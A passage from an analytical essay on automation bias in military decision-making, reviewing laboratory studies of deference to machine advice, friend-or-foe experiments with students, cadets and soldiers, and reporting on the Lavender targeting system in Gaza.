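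The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also produced no general preference for it. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check, since the bias disappeared once people could see both sources. That is reasonable, but the students in the scenario studies had no second task to distract them and knew exactly how reliable each source was. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, believed that their system would never confuse aircraft with missiles.

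When the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to act in the car and reactor scenarios, students tended to side with whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, this preference was strongest when failing to shut down might release radioactivity. This complicates the simulator results. The aid's wrong directions told students to act when the gauges often indicated that no action was needed, so some of what looks like obedience to a machine may be a preference for action. That preference may matter even more in air defence, where a crew that expects a missile has an obvious reason to fear waiting.

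Divided attention may explain some of the failure to check. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators performed significantly worse, and knew less about what was going on, when they supervised 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. But *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, a 2016 review of 40 studies by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, found that people with only one task also showed the bias, typically when they were making a diagnosis and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Giving an operator fewer screens may achieve little if checking a single target still means comparing several databases.

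The role of responsibility is harder to test. People often put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cummings suggests that operators may treat a computer as another member of the group and hand over some of the responsibility along with the work, and sees this as one source of the moral buffer that the ICRC warns about. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors, but this is only a correlation. They may have stopped checking because they felt less responsible, or they may have given that as the reason afterwards.

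Cummings concludes that as few people as possible should take part in a decision. This conflicts with the Navy's practice of having several sailors identify a track and with the Army's decision to add people to Patriot command posts. In an experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, Skitka found no significant difference between the two groups. The co-pilots in the pairs were told to help watch the instruments, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

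### Why a steady record makes errors harder to catch

Operators learn how much checking a machine needs by watching it work. If its performance varies, they keep finding errors and have a reason to keep checking. But if its performance is steady, almost every check confirms what they expected, and they shift their attention to other tasks that seem to need it more.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor an automated system in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched for engine faults. For some participants the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low. People with the variable system caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those with the steady system caught 33%. The difference appeared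 after about 20 minutes. When watching for faults was the only task, people caught nearly all of them with either system.

Checking a reliable machine less often is often sensible, because checking takes time from other work. But operators form habits around the usual case and can't tell in advance which case will be the exception. If one output in 100 is wrong, an operator who reviews 50 a week gets a wrong one about every two weeks. If one in 1,000 is wrong, that happens about every 20 weeks, and an operator who changes posts after a year will have had two or three chances to learn what an error looks like. If errors are hard to verify, the operator may miss those chances and conclude that the machine is never wrong.

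To keep crews alert without making the weapon less reliable, trainers can put false tracks into exercises, as Hawley's proposals for Patriot crews implied. Crews then see more errors than the real system produces, although they may learn to expect errors only in exercises.

### What researchers have tried as a remedy

Skitka's crew experiment also tested three kinds of instruction and a warning on the screen. Other experiments made people answer for their performance. The results were mixed:

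| Remedy | Participants | Wrong directions followed | Unannounced events missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second crew member | Students | No effect | No effect |
| An instruction to verify every direction | Students | No effect | No effect |
| The word "Verify" beside each direction | Students | No effect | No effect |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error | Students | Fewer | No effect |
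| Having to justify one's performance | Students | Fewer | Fewer |
| Having to justify one's performance | Pilots | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Telling people to check did not make them do it reliably. Explaining how automation misleads people worked better. Students given this explanation still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, or more than two in five, but students told only that they could check followed 3.84. The published version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, likewise reports that the training reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A plausible reason is that a wrong direction gives a trained person something to suspect, while an event the machine misses gives no signal.

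The effect of accountability seems to depend on who is held accountable. Cummings describes an experiment in which students who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, so it may mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more. A rule that makes operators answerable for each strike doesn't guarantee that they will check the automation more carefully.

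Changing the interface is more promising, though it has drawbacks. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those given none, and those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended showing pilots the aircraft's condition instead of advising them what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Operators who have to work out the answer themselves are more likely to look at the evidence, but they also lose good advice, sometimes when they have too little time to manage without it.

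The evidence so far is discouraging for the many designers of AI systems who hope to solve automation bias by showing users why the software reached its answer. Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025) and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti prefer designs that make users verify the answer themselves.

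Correcting an AI system's mistakes takes effort, which users tend to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a large randomised experiment in which people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a targeting system where approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason, the interface would encourage approval.

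No single remedy is likely to work for every cause. Alberdi (2009), writing about computer alerts and drawing on a health care case study, argues that the term "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective fixes. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the reasons people miss what a machine misses.

### From students to crews under fire

Expertise gives only limited protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. It is uncertain whether combat experience protects air-defence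 crews in the same way, since a radiologist reads thousands of scans and most crews never fire at a real target.

The students knew that nobody would die if they pressed the wrong button. Danger might make a crew check more carefully, or it might narrow their attention, as the Navy's experts thought it had on the Vincennes. Researchers can't reproduce that danger in a laboratory, for reasons of ethics and cost. Cummings and colleagues write that, given the laboratory evidence, it is "not surprising" that Patriot operators did not veto the system's decisions under the added stress of combat. That claim is too strong for the F/A-18 shootdown, where the officer who gave the order meant only to prepare the launchers. Experiments in which AI advises people on telling friend from foe are closer to the military decision, but they also lack the danger.

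Errors are also much more common in experiments than they should be in a weapon. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 cases out of 100, because an experiment with one error in 10,000 would take far too long. A real crew would see fewer errors and, if the findings on steady automation hold, would be less prepared for each one. In this respect, the problem is probably worse in real use than in the laboratory.

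The laboratory evidence probably also overstates how much human checking can achieve. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and they knew it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an IFF panel that was consistent with the false classification, and the Gettysburg's crew had IFF equipment that kept failing. The laboratory error rates therefore apply best to someone at a desk reviewing a list of proposed targets who can call up independent evidence on each one. They apply much less to a crew with a minute to decide and nothing reliable to check against.

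## Experiments with AI advice on telling friend from foe

In three recent studies, people decided whether a target was friendly or hostile, received advice from a machine or a person, and could then change their answer. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance. The published rates at which people deferred to a machine's advice range from 3.9% to 67%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what participants could check and which trials the researchers counted.

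### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

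The robot, which did not process the images, agreed with half of each participant's answers and disagreed with the other half, whether or not the answers were right. Its script described it as able to analyse such images but fallible, and left the final decision to the participant. The first experiment used 135 undergraduates in a laboratory, and the second used 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
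| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 20% in accuracy, but that figure covers only the trials where the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so the loss over all 12 trials was roughly half as large.

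The students' figures imply that they gave way to the robot about 53% of the time when they had been right and about 72% when they had been wrong, so they did not simply adopt its judgment. The figures for the online adults are less consistent. If 65% of them started out right and 67.3% reversed, accuracy could fall to 41.3% only if those who had been right were more likely to give way, but the regression in the same paper showed the opposite. The adults may have started with better answers on the trials where the robot disagreed, but the exact size of the fall in accuracy is doubtful.

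Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each identification. Their initial confidence was about 55. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident (about 49 or 50) than those who kept them (about 66 or 67). Students who reversed were almost exactly as confident afterward as before, and online adults who reversed gained only about four points. People who kept their answers when the robot disagreed lost eight or nine points.

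When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the robot was guessing and its agreement contained no information. This did not reduce accuracy in the experiment, because the answer stayed the same. But an operator who has become more confident for no reason will probably be slower to look for contrary evidence.

Whether to call this automation bias depends on the definition. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believes the robot is better should defer to it, so the mistake was in the belief. The robot's frequent disagreement was only limited evidence that it was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred this from it. Someone who is right 65% of the time should expect even a perfect adviser to disagree on about four trials in 12, and this robot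 disagreed on six. The participants had little other evidence, because nobody told them which answers had been right.

The narrow sense of the term fits this experiment poorly, because the only contrary evidence people had was their memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second. The experiment shows how people treat a machine when they are unsure and cannot check. Their situation is closer to that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado than to that of Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges.

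The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people changed their answers. The students reversed their answers as often when the robot was an image on a screen as when it was a life-sized humanoid in the room. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of the answers that a talking humanoid disagreed with, 68.9% for a talking box with cameras, and 65.1% for a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which is the closest of the three to a real targeting display. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people would have been less swayed by a colleague who disagreed just as often.

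People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues think that operators might therefore resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire. The students Skitka tested tended to act instead, but for them acting meant something like shutting down a reactor. A crew that believes a missile is approaching has motives both to hold fire and to shoot, since shooting may kill someone and holding fire may kill the crew.

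### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, did include human advisers. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Australia. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only people in cities.

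Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they had been right. In the ten scored rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. After each answer, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, except in one of the nine conditions, where they got no advice and could not change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for this kind of task or was still going through it.

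Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, while those who know a little would trust it too much because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. People who know a lot would rely on it about as much as is warranted. To test these predictions, they scored each respondent's familiarity with AI, factual knowledge and practical experience, combined the scores into an index of "AI background", and estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after AI advice.

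| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity (hearing and reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but it plots how often people changed their answers. Half of the advice was right, so a change could have corrected a mistake or introduced one. The rates also don't support the labels "averse" and "well calibrated", because the supposedly averse beginners changed their answers more often than the supposedly well-calibrated experts.

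The paper's appendix has better evidence for calibration. Horowitz and Kahn measured what share of switches corrected an error among respondents who had done badly in practice. The share rose from around 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. Someone who guessed and then switched blindly would correct an error in about 50% of switches, so the more knowledgeable respondents seem to have been choosing which advice to take.

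The far end of the curve also represents few respondents. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background index that runs from 0 to 1. The regression behind the overall curve contains the terms 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*², where *b* is the index. These terms peak at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and more than three-quarters of respondents scored below that. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody had. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%, close to the beginners' 20%.

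The simple averages fit the theory better. They peak near the middle of the range, at about 0.2, and fall after 0.31. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the claim that reliance grows with a little knowledge, but gives less support to any claim about how far it falls among experts. The difference between the lowest point and the peak is about five percentage points, which is smaller than the effect of skill at the task. People who misidentified all five practice aircraft changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all five correctly.

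Respondents changed their answers most often on the advice of a well-tested human analyst, so they did not defer to machines in general. When the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a partly tested algorithm to a human who is still learning. The survey's information about testing had little effect on people with low trust in AI, who seem to have already made up their minds about the technology.

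A weakness of the survey is that most people did badly at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, even with no time limit, nothing covered and feedback after every answer. Many respondents may not have understood the task or tried very hard at it. A person who is guessing does no worse, on average, by taking advice that is right half the time, so some of the apparent over-reliance did not reduce accuracy.

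### The cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In theory, officers used to fast decisions might rely on a machine, or their training might teach them when not to.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The paper gives this result in two forms, which differ because they describe the same kind of mistake over different sets of trials. The third row below is an estimate from the published totals.

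| Trials counted | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI advice in the easier rounds, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong AI advice only (predicted by a regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Wrong AI advice that contradicted a right first answer (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets received AI advice 516 times and the public 1,592 times. Cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times (3.9%) and the public 143 times (9.0%). But about half of the advice was right, and those trials gave participants no chance to follow wrong advice. The regression excludes them, which roughly halves the denominator and so roughly doubles the rates. The regression covers 870 trials instead of the expected 1,050 or so, probably because some people skipped the questions on their attitudes to AI.

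The rates of 8.3% and 18.2% understate how often bad advice changed a good answer, because they include cases where the first answer was already wrong and the advice agreed with it. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If they did equally well in the easier scored rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times for the cadets and 414 times for the public. Dividing the 20 and 143 mistakes by those numbers gives the third row. The time limit and the covered features probably lowered the cadets' accuracy somewhat, so their true rate may have been a little above 10%. The gap between the groups is wider by this measure than by either published one.

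### Whether West Point taught them

The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, scoring 0.53 against 0.27 on the knowledge quiz. More of them found AI exciting, but more also called it dangerous. The public agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Defense One (2026), reporting on the study, wrote that this and other efforts "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues think the training probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

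In the regression, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's after controlling for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background, so these factors don't fully explain the gap. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but in this sample they did not. The regression fitted a straight line, which could miss a rise followed by a fall, so it doesn't refute the earlier curve. But it leaves the link between AI education and the cadets' performance without direct support.

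There are several other possible reasons for the difference. People were not assigned to West Point at random, and the academy may simply admit careful ones. Of the 529 cadets the course director invited, 236 completed the survey in return for a little extra course credit, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when chatbots were not yet a normal part of student life. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, since recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. They are right about recognition, but familiarity with technology may still affect whether someone believes an algorithm.

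Effort may be the strongest rival explanation. The cadets scored well above chance in practice and the public did not, so the cadets had more reason to keep their own answers. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a very rough measure of skill or attention. The result also rests on only 20 cadet mistakes. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course before the experiment and the rest to take it afterwards.

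One difference between the cadets and the public may reflect the cadets' training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not, while the public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, without explaining why, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as justified confidence, and it is a sensible response to a true statement about testing. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding to an assurance, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had also learned that they could trust their system.

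### Agreement counted as aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report rates of algorithm aversion, their term for rejecting correct advice, of 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that the cadets were better at resisting bad advice but no better at accepting good advice. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the aversion count seems to include people who had agreed with the advice all along.

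The reported trial totals seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, although the paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. That should produce about 524 trials for the 236 cadets and 1,560 for the 702 members of the public, close to the reported 516 and 1,592. With the filter, there would be only about half as many.

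If the advice was right in half of these trials, the cadets received right advice about 258 times and the public about 796 times. The paper counts 229 and 718 rejections of that advice, or around 90% in each group. But it defines following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who correctly answers "enemy", gets the same advice from the algorithm and keeps the answer appears to count as averse to algorithms.

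A corrected figure needs the number of first answers that were right, which the paper does not give for these rounds. Practice scores can stand in for it:

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with right AI advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right (at practice accuracy) | 199 | 414 |
| Right advice that contradicted the first answer | 59 | 382 |
| Of those, advice rejected | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

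These numbers are rough, because the cadets' rejection rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70% if chance had given them a dozen more or fewer trials with right advice. Still, the estimate suggests that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this but reported evidence against it.

Even rejecting contradictory advice half the time would not show an aversion to algorithms, because people tend to stick with their first answer whoever disagrees with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in oneself. Their comparison with human analysts shows no sign that cadets or the public disliked taking advice from a machine. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of AI advice and 6.1% of human advice, and the public did so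 after 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively.

Aversion may still be a real danger for crews with good equipment, but the paper's two examples, the 44% figure and the Vincennes, are not good evidence of it.

### Why the rates of deference differ

The results look less contradictory when the studies are compared on how often people who were initially right changed their answers after the machine disagreed. Holbrook's students did so about 53% of the time, the young members of the public in the aircraft test about 35%, and the cadets about 10%. The nine-country survey can be adjusted in a similar way. Its respondents changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice, but the advice contradicted them only about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer when the advice agreed with it, as in the drone experiments, they changed roughly 46% of the answers that the advice contradicted.

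The rest of the gap probably has most to do with whether people could check the AI's advice. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so the students had only a fading memory to check against. In the easier aircraft rounds, anyone who had learned the guide could tell the right answer from the shape of the wings and tail. Most of the cadets had learned it, and they rarely gave way to the AI's advice. Many of the public apparently had not, so they were in much the same position as the students.

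Time pressure explains less of people's deference to AI advice than one might expect, although extra time does help those who have something to look at. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer, yet they deferred the most. In the nine-country survey, the harder rounds allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, but switching after AI advice rose by only about 3.5 percentage points.

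Emphasizing the stakes did not prevent deference either. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. The aircraft test used nothing as vivid, and its participants deferred less. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to show that high stakes increase deference, and no real lives depended on the answers.

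In all three studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Operators of real weapons often get the machine's label first. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado began with a missile symbol on the screen and never had an independent opinion. Asking for an answer first may therefore make people more resistant to the advice than they would be at a console. It could also help reduce over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators think before the AI's recommendation appears, or showing it only on request, since similar measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals.

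The participants also had no chance to learn to trust the machine from experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tried to build radiologists' trust in the system by making the first ten suggestions correct. An air-defence crew may see months of correct labels before the first wrong one, and neither the drone task nor the aircraft test measures how that affects people.

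### Serving soldiers

Most cadets have never operated a weapon system outside training. A larger experiment tested 2,015 personnel from the Israeli military, which already has AI targeting software, on a replica of a real decision-support system. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published the results in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" rather than the automation bias many people had feared.

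Participants in one experiment judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), which described the project before the results were out, left open which source they would trust more. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that they approved more strikes when the intelligence came from human analysts. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the participants received more detailed information.

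This is better evidence about soldiers than the cadet study because of who took part. It also measures something different. A lower approval rate for AI intelligence shows that soldiers were warier of the machine than of a colleague, but not that they were too wary, which would depend on how accurate each source was. Suppose soldiers approved 60% of strikes based on AI intelligence and 70% of those based on human analysis, but only half of the targets in each group were valid. They would seem averse to the algorithm even though they approved too many of its targets.

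The effect of the extra detail can also be read in two ways. The abstract describes it as making people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But its effect on the decisions was to close the gap in approval, and Romeo and Conti warn in their review that accepting recommendations more readily does not necessarily mean making better decisions. To distinguish between these readings, an experiment would have to include some mistaken strikes and test whether the extra detail helped soldiers catch them.

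According to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments at Schneier on Security, men, people with conservative views and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, approvals depend partly on factors unrelated to the machine or the target. Another commenter wonders whether the soldiers were more cautious because they knew that researchers were watching. That is a fair question about any study of this kind, but it matters more here because the study found that people were cautious. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on the conditions that push people one way or the other.

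*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. They made some decisions with "vision AI", software that adds labels such as "person" or "vehicle" to the screen, and others without it. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple situations, where participants trusted their own eyes. This fits the idea that people rely on a machine when they are unsure. But the labels did not include advice on whether to shoot, so participants had less to defer to than Holbrook's did. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes more broadly that people may not always take the software's data into account, although most researchers assume they do.

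People may also accept a machine's answer to a factual question but reject its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the advice blindly. However, people's written explanations are weak evidence of what influenced them, and a targeting system rarely gives moral advice. It labels a person or building as an enemy target, which sounds like a fact, and the moral decision then depends on that label.

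The drone and aircraft experiments also did not test errors of omission. The adviser in both always commented on a target that the participant was already looking at, so nobody had to notice one that the machine had missed. Kahn and colleagues list this as a limit of their design. It matters for air defence, where the attacker may be an aircraft that never triggers an alert. The cadets' low error rate does not show whether they would have spotted such an aircraft.

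## The Lavender system and target approval in Gaza

Lavender is software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to rate people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. People with high scores became proposed targets for air strikes, and intelligence officers approved them. Abraham (2024) first made the system public in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The investigation rests mainly on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said.

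Participants in the experiments were free to reject the machine's advice. Whether Lavender is a case of automation bias depends mainly on whether the Israeli officers had the same freedom.

### From a score to a strike

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts from a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unknown. A high score therefore means that a person resembles the confirmed militants, which is weaker than evidence of membership.

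Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. One source told Abraham that the training data also included civil defence workers, which would make other civilians with similar communication patterns look like militants.

Someone then had to choose the score above which a person became a target. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his home, and the air force bombed the house.

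Lavender doesn't release weapons, so it is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, classifies it the same way. Wolf, writing on the legal duty to verify targets, notes that such systems have a human in the loop by definition, but the definition doesn't require that human to check anything before deciding. The approval step is relevant to supervised weapons because a weapon that waits for consent depends on the same kind of decision. The analysts also had better conditions for checking than air-defence operators do, because they weren't facing an incoming missile.

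### What the officers described

The officers said that before this war, the army bombed targets in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after cross-checking the evidence at length. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank. Analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people that thoroughly.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. From then on, Abraham reports, officers were in effect to treat a name as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. They still checked that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. did this by listening for a male voice.

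The evidence for the main claims varies:

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 37,000 people on the list | Four anonymous officers |
| About 20 seconds per target | One anonymous officer, B. |
| A check only of the target's sex | Anonymous officers, and later one anonymous source of The Washington Post |
| About 10% of names wrong | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check |
| A ranking and a threshold for attack | Anonymous officers, and a military commander's recorded lecture |

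The 20-second figure became the best-known detail, and later writers overgeneralized it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers", but B. was describing his own practice at one stage of the process. He said that an examination of the expected civilian deaths still followed.

If, as the army assumed, no militants were women, checking that a target was male never rejected a real militant. The check also could not catch a man whom Lavender had listed by mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, so the check missed nearly all cases of the most common error.

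At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 wrong names. The true number was probably higher. Sampling error is a fairly small problem, because a sample of 300 with 90% correct would put the true accuracy between about 86% and 93%. The bigger problem is that the threshold moved. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the software began flagging police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Suppose the first threshold lists 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower one adds 10,000, 30% of them wrongly. The list then has 5,000 wrong names instead of 2,000. Its error rate is nearly 17%, but an officer who still relied on the original sample would assume it was 10%.

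### The military's denial

In its response to the Guardian, the IDF said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and require commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

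The first denial is hard to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The commander of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The lecture predated the war's procedures, so it supports the officers' account of the software but not of the reviews.

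The second part of the denial and the officers' testimony could both be true. Officers under pressure may have done less than a directive required of analysts, with or without their superiors' permission. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

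### What later reporting added

A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 and reprinted by the NZ Herald drew on documents and more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Three confirmed that Lavender scored people by their likelihood of being militants. Two said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that "they cut the work in half" at the beginning of the war, and that sometimes "they cut all the work".

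The Post also reported that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites, took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite the investigation in a footnote that calls the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The Post's figures partly support the footnote, since even the shortest review was nine times as long as B.'s. But the Post also reported that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male, which takes seconds. Practice probably varied between units and weeks, so B.'s account may be accurate without being typical.

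More testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Abraham and Szor (2026) in *‘NAZA’*, its directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. That is more than the six in the 2024 reporting, but the film isn't independent confirmation, because Abraham conducted interviews for both and had already published some of the film's testimony. Woodcock and Rehak's legal analysis also relies partly on the earlier journalism.

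On 11 September, the IDF rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military. Two weeks later, a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that all the witnesses worked in the first, without access to the rest, according to *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (i24NEWS, 2026). This assumes that the witnesses did serve, although the official may have worked out their roles from the film. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that in a detailed rebuttal on 1 October, the IDF denied that it had let AI select targets.

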